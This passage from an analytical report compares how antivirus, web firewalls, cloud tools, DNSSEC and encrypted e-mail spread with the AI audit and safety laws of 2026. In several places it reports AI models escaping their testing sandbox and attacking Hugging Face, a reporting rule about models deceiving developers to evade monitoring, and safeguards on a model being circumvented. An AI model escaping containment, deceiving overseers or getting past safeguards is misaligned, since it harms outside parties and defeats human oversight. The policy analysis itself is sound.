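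The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and whether its internal controls work. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. The developer writes its own framework and sets the thresholds, so a developer that promises little could pass easily. The audit resembles a SOC 2 report in that respect, but the auditor must also have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

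The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, mostly requiring death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer to escape monitoring, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

The penalties would not force a reluctant developer to comply. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for skipping the audit the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest developer the law covers, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a developer that cared only about money might prefer the fine, though the state could count several violations at once. By contrast, two months of Visa's fines cost a shop more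 than a web application firewall.

Developers may comply anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. A company that expects to commission audits regardless gains when its large rivals have to pay for them too. Companies may also support bills to shape the rules. When Newsom signed the California laws, which OpenAI had backed, the company called for national requirements.

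The audit market will be small at first. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn $50 million, about half of what customers were paying for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS by the summer of 2026. A federal law overriding state laws might not destroy that business, since the House draft would have required audits twice as often. Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own only if that rule includes independent audits.

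### Whether demand moved with the deadlines

The European delay is a test of whether companies buy assurance mainly to meet deadlines. If they do, spending on assurance for high-risk systems should have dropped once companies had 16 more months, while work on rules that kept their dates should have continued.

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were relieved by the delay to the high-risk rules, although the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August. Their relief suggests that the original date was forcing them to do work they would rather have done later. It does not show that anyone cancelled a contract, and sales figures for assurance before and after the amendment would be much better evidence.

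The financial benefit of waiting is modest. If a bank plans to spend $300,000 on testing and documenting a credit-scoring system, paying 16 months later at 8 percent interest saves it about $29,000. Because the standards are unfinished, some early work might also be wasted. If there is a one-in-four chance of wasting a third of it, waiting saves another $25,000 on average. A bank that only wants to satisfy the act has good reason to stop, though one that needs the system tested for its own reasons might well carry on.

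The missing standards make the test harder to interpret, because a drop in spending could come from the later deadline or from uncertainty about what to buy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the deadline but left the substance of the act largely unchanged. If she is right, most of the demand has been postponed and should return in 2027, unless lawmakers move the date again.

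American developers began publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. Most of the 12 or more companies with frameworks published them before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025, which probably explains much of the increase that year. This suggests that companies can be led to publish documents by a public promise with a deadline, even without a law. However, writing a framework is much easier than opening a company to auditors, and no comparable group of developers has promised AAL-2 audits by a set date.

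The summer's incidents can also explain only part of the state regulation, because California, New York and Illinois had all enacted their frontier laws before Hugging Face reported its intrusion, Illinois by ten days. The clearest reaction came on 18 September, when LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor, facing alarm over AI incidents, had revived parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. His order went to state agencies, so developers won't know what it requires of them until the agencies finish their work.

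## Comparing the timelines and testing the comparison

### The four dates side by side

Illinois enacted its audit law too early for the Hugging Face intrusion to have prompted it. The table below puts the other products' dates side by side so that they can be checked in the same way. "(e)" marks an estimate. The last column covers only large organizations, because there is little evidence about small ones.

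| Product | First sale | Landmark incident | First binding requirement | Use by most potential buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | 1987 (e) | Morris worm, 1988 | 2004 (e) | 1991 to 1996 (e) |
| WAF | 1999 | CardSystems, 2005 | 2008 | 2010 to 2019 (e) |
| Cloud tools (CSPM) | 2011 (e) | Capital One, 2019 | 2024 (e) | 2025 (e) |
| AI security products | 2022 (e) | Hugging Face, 2026 | None so far | Not established |
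| AI assurance for frontier developers | 2023 (e) | Hugging Face, 2026 | 2028 | Not reached |

Several first-sale dates are proxies. McAfee began distributing his shareware scanner in 1987, and the earliest cloud security vendor, Dome9, started business in 2011 but may have made its first sale later. METR's 2023 test of GPT-4 may not have been a sale.

The requirement dates depend on what counts as a requirement. The card industry's 2008 rule let merchants test their websites instead of installing a WAF. If only a rule without that alternative counts, the WAF date moves to 2025, when most large companies already had a WAF. The 2024 order on cloud settings covered only civilian federal agencies and came with free checking tools. The assurance row covers only audits of frontier developers, so it excludes the bias audits of automated hiring software that New York City has required since 2023.

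Evidence conflicts on how widely organizations use AI security products. Most organizations in Proofpoint's survey reported having AI security controls, but hardly any of Palo Alto Networks' customers had bought its main AI security product.

### How the gaps change with the choice of incident

Antivirus software took 4 to 9 years to go from first sale to majority use, WAFs took 11 to 20 years and cloud tools took about 14. The first requirement came 17 years after the first sale for antivirus software, 9 years for WAFs and 13 years for cloud tools. These gaps are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by up to a year.

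The other gaps depend on which incident counts as the landmark. A minus sign in the next table means the requirement or majority use came before the incident.

| Product and incident | Years from first sale to incident | Years from incident to requirement | Years from incident to majority use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus: Morris worm, 1988 | 1 | 16 | 3 to 8 |
| Antivirus: Michelangelo, 1992 | 5 | 12 | −1 to 4 |
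| Antivirus: ILOVEYOU, 2000 | 13 | 4 | −9 to −4 |
| WAF: CardSystems, 2005 | 6 | 3 | 5 to 14 |
| WAF: Heartland, 2009 | 10 | −1 | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud tools: open buckets, 2017 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Cloud tools: Capital One, 2019 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| AI security: Samsung, 2023 | 1 | – | – |
| AI security: Hugging Face, 2026 | 4 | – | – |
| AI assurance: Hugging Face, 2026 | 3 | 2 | – |

Antivirus rules came four years after ILOVEYOU but sixteen years after the Morris worm, so the choice of incident can make regulation look fast or slow. Choosing by damage would favour the later worms. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. By then, most PCs in large organizations had had antivirus software for at least three years.

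### Testing the three claims

All five products were on sale before their landmark incident, whichever incident we treat as the landmark. Landmark incidents therefore did not start any of these categories, although smaller incidents sometimes did. Solomon, for example, wrote his antivirus toolkit after an outbreak at a single client.

Incidents could still have increased use of the products, but majority use came anywhere from 9 years before the incident to 14 years after it, with no typical delay. Famous thefts also happened so often that it is easy to find one near a given date. The CardSystems, TJX and Heartland thefts became public in 2005, 2007 and 2009, so any date from 2005 to 2011 falls within two years of one of them.

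Of the three older products, only WAFs fit the claim that mandates create the market. Most large organizations adopted them after the 2008 deadline, though prices were falling in the same years. Antivirus software reached majority use at least eight years before the card industry required it, and cloud security tools spread among large companies without a rule that named them.

The timelines support the claim about cheap or built-in products slightly more. The scanner that cost almost nothing to try spread fastest, and the WAF that cost $15,000 per server spread slowly. But Microsoft's built-in scanner arrived in 1993, midway through the period when antivirus software passed the halfway mark, so the dates cannot separate the effect of a low price from the effect of bundling. Three cases are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as how fast the number of PCs or cloud accounts grew.

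All three markets also succeeded. People write a vendor's history because its product sold, so whatever came before the sales looks like a cause. Known attacks preceded all three markets, but that helps explain their growth only if protections that failed to spread had no known attacks before them. Two protections that stayed rare provide a way to check this.

### Signed internet addresses

When someone types in a website's name, a computer called a resolver, often run by their internet provider, looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). An attacker who gets the resolver to accept a forged answer can send visitors to a fake site. DNSSEC lets a domain's owner sign its address records so that a resolver can reject forgeries.

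For this to work, the owner has to sign the records, the registry that runs the domain's ending (such as .com) has to publish a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the visitor's resolver has to check the signature. The registry's step is called secure delegation.

Engineers published the current DNSSEC specification in 2005. A federal requirement followed in late 2006, but it covered only systems rated as moderate or high impact. Agencies had rated most of their DNS servers as low impact, so little changed, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST put DNSsec into play* (2009).

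In July 2008, the public learned that the researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a fast way to forge DNS answers. Within weeks, the White House Office of Management and Budget responded with a memo telling agencies to sign all their .gov domains by December 2009 (OMB 2008).

Most agencies missed the deadline. CircleID's *US Govt Agencies Fail to Meet Security Mandate for DNSSEC* (2010) reports a study of more than 2,900 .gov domains, most of which were still unsigned nine months later. A few were signed incorrectly. By March 2012, 57 percent of 359 agencies had signed, according to a DNS security vendor's count reported in Route Fifty's *Agencies way behind in using DNSSEC to secure .gov domains* (2012). The government had meanwhile set up a team to help agencies and begun monitoring their domains continuously. Rose (2012), in *DNSSEC Deployment in .gov*, credits these steps with increasing the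 number of signed domains. Rose worked for NIST, which supported the programme.

*State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (Internet Society, 2016) reports that about 88 percent of the .gov domains measured were signed at the end of 2016, compared with about 0.5 percent of .com domains. The rule covered .gov domains but not .com domains, though both groups faced the same attack and could use the same protection. Agencies differ from ordinary domain owners in other ways, but a gap that large is strong evidence that the mandate increased signing once the government followed up on it.

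About 45 percent of Dutch domains and more than half of Czech ones were signed at the same date, although no rule required ordinary owners in either country to sign. The Dutch registry had given a discount for signed domains, which rewarded the companies that sell domains for signing them on their customers' behalf.

Elsewhere, DNSSEC use has barely moved. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that 7 percent of domains had secure delegation in 2025 and that resolvers check signatures for 36 percent of users. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) puts secure delegation at 18 percent among the 1,000 most popular domains, whose owners can surely afford it. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), an analysis of traffic data from the network company Cloudflare, found that 9.9 percent of lookups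 went to signed domains but only 0.57 percent were validated from end to end.

Domain owners need to replace DNSSEC keys from time to time, and they bear the risk that a mistake will make their domain unreachable. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* argues that this upkeep holds adoption back more than the technology's poor reputation does. Its author checked 905 domains in August 2026 and found DNSSEC on 33.8 percent of government domains outside the American mandate, 20.4 percent of those of the largest cloud companies and 2.9 percent of those of sports brands. He chose the domains by hand, so the rates can't be generalized to whole industries.

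Several national registries now update the key fingerprints automatically. Registries for .com and other general endings need approval from ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, to do the same. ICANN's approval matters because .com alone has 42 percent of all domains. In August 2026, ICANN's security committee (SSAC) recommended automation as standard practice in *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), but that has not yet changed the figures.

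### Encrypted e-mail

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the recipient can read it, not the companies that carry it. PGP, a program that does this for e-mail, has been available since 1991, and a rival standard, S/MIME, is built into many e-mail programs. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) measured the use of both at a large university. Of 37,089 users, 5.46 percent had ever used either. Of about 81.6 million e-mails, only 0.06 percent, or roughly 49,000, were encrypted.

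The main obstacle to encrypting messages is that the recipient must already have a key, as *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) points out. If 5.46 percent of people have keys and people write to each other at random, only about 0.3 percent of messages have a key at both ends. Someone who sets up encryption alone therefore gains almost nothing, whereas a virus scanner protects a company even if no other company installs one.

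Even among S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, which contain their keys, an average of only 3.36 percent of messages were encrypted. This was partly because keys were hard to manage across several devices and programs.

Motivated people can manage to use PGP. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (Borradaile, Kretschmer et al., 2021) reports a survey of activists from nine American social movement groups who had attended a training workshop. More than half were still using PGP 6 to 40 months later. But they had volunteered for the training, and those doing riskier activism were less likely to keep using PGP, the opposite of what we would expect if danger drove adoption.

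In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, who did not have to create or exchange keys themselves. PGP has not brought encryption to e-mail on that scale in three decades, and e-mail has no single owner who could turn it on for everyone.

### Starting, spreading and using well

DNSSEC and encrypted e-mail weaken two of the three claims. Both protected against known attacks, and the Kaminsky flaw was severe enough to prompt a government order within weeks, yet most owners of .com domains did not adopt DNSSEC. Both were also free or nearly free. A low price helps only if adoption also takes little effort, so bundling and defaults should be considered separately from price.

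All five older protections started in much the same way, with specialists noticing a weakness in a new technology and building a remedy before the public had heard of the problem. The failures also started this way, so this kind of start is a poor guide to success.

Products spread when buyers could benefit without others adopting them and could leave most of the work to someone else. Cloud scanners that need no installation meet both conditions. Encrypted e-mail met neither, and DNSSEC met the second only where a registry or its resellers took over the work. A mandate can make up for a weak benefit to the buyer, as it did for DNSSEC on .gov domains.

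Getting buyers to use a protection well also took expert help and regular checks. Under the federal order of 2008, agencies produced late and faulty signatures until specialists helped them and somebody checked the results every day. The card industry's rule on WAFs had no comparable checks for years, and some shops left their filters in monitor mode.

### How AI differs

AI products change faster than these markets formed. Even antivirus software took at least four years to reach majority use, and Illinois left 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. Attackers have also become faster. Healey writes that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations need an average of 243 days to fix one. An AI safety tool that spreads as slowly as WAFs did could be obsolete before most companies own it.

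A few developers supply most of the advanced models, while the older markets had millions of separate owners of PCs and websites. One developer's default safeguards therefore reach all its customers, and a government can act directly on a single company. In June 2026 Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and the US government imposed export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. No public mandate for WAFs or cloud tools worked so quickly, but such controls depend on officials' judgement in each case and don't reach models that people have already downloaded.

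The same concentration gives developers influence over the rules. Csernatoni (2026) argues in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that developers keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of scrutiny. When card companies wrote security rules for shops, their member banks bore part of the shops' losses. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but the losses may fall on people who have no contract with them.

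Infected PCs attacked strangers, but they usually troubled their owners too, which gave the owners some reason to clean them. A model that breaks into another company, by contrast, may cause its developer little direct loss. The closest precedent is DNSSEC, where the domain owner does the work and visitors get most of the benefit. Hardly any owners adopted it voluntarily.

There is also no agreed test of whether an AI safety tool works. Antivirus testers could at least count how many known viruses a scanner caught, though vendors argued over which viruses to use. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would ask auditors to make highly subjective decisions without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. Xinhua reports a similar objection to California's auditor laws from the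 Business Software Alliance, a trade group. Both groups represent companies that would bear the cost of audits, but they are right that the standards are unfinished.

Incidents inside an AI developer can also stay private, whereas viruses spread on customers' own machines, and state laws have forced companies to disclose many data breaches since 2003. California's frontier AI law requires developers to tell the state about an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also excludes tests of the kind OpenAI was running. The intrusion became public because Hugging Face noticed and reported it. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the incident.

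At the time, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. A month later, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also listed Meta. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence on the details. If the number of known incidents depends on which companies choose to disclose them, buyers cannot use it to estimate how likely an incident is, and in the Gordon-Loeb model they may spend too little on security.

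### Do warnings lead to precautions?

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a frightening but limited accident, often called a warning shot, would lead to precautions. In his 2022 essay *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares doubts that it would, because governments did so little to restrict dangerous virus research after COVID-19. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls the hope that a large shock will bring the world to its senses "a fantasy".

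*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a more detailed argument, listing eight conditions for a warning to work. The event must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, surprise people and be blamed on AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and a workable response must already exist. The essay compares two cyberattacks. The attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage but was arguably the most widely felt cyberattack in American history. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little impression outside the security trade.

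By these conditions, the Hugging Face intrusion was sudden and clearly caused by AI, but it disrupted hardly anyone's daily life. The condition about turning against AI matters for the essay's aim of halting AI development, but vendors don't need it to be met. If a scare leads companies to buy AI for defence, the essay counts it as a failed warning, but security firms gain customers. A warning can therefore raise sales of security products without producing the audits or limits that would protect outsiders.

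*Warning shots* argues instead that governments can act without a disaster once politicians realise that AI threatens them personally. It cites nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion. That example also counts against the argument, because the first governments to understand the danger responded by building the bombs. The reaction to Mythos may be a better example. By Kahn and Forlini's account, the model's hacking ability alarmed American officials, and President Trump issued an order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. But the order only invited developers to submit models for testing and ruled out mandatory licensing.

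Members of Congress quickly proposed bills in response to the intrusion. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and draws on a broader, earlier bill, appeared the same day (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A bill on security standards for AI agents followed in September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). None of these bills had become law by early December.

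Another warning, the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, may have moved the Senate more. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people with knowledge of the Senate negotiations told the news site Semafor that his resignation had largely motivated the senators' safety bill. A history that looked only for security incidents would miss it.

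*Preparing for a warning shot* takes the middle position that the response could be good or bad and that preparation can influence which. DNSSEC supports this, since the White House could order agencies to adopt it within weeks of the Kaminsky flaw's disclosure because engineers had published the specification three years earlier. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for a safe frontier model, so a law passed in a hurry after the next incident could probably require only documents and procedures.
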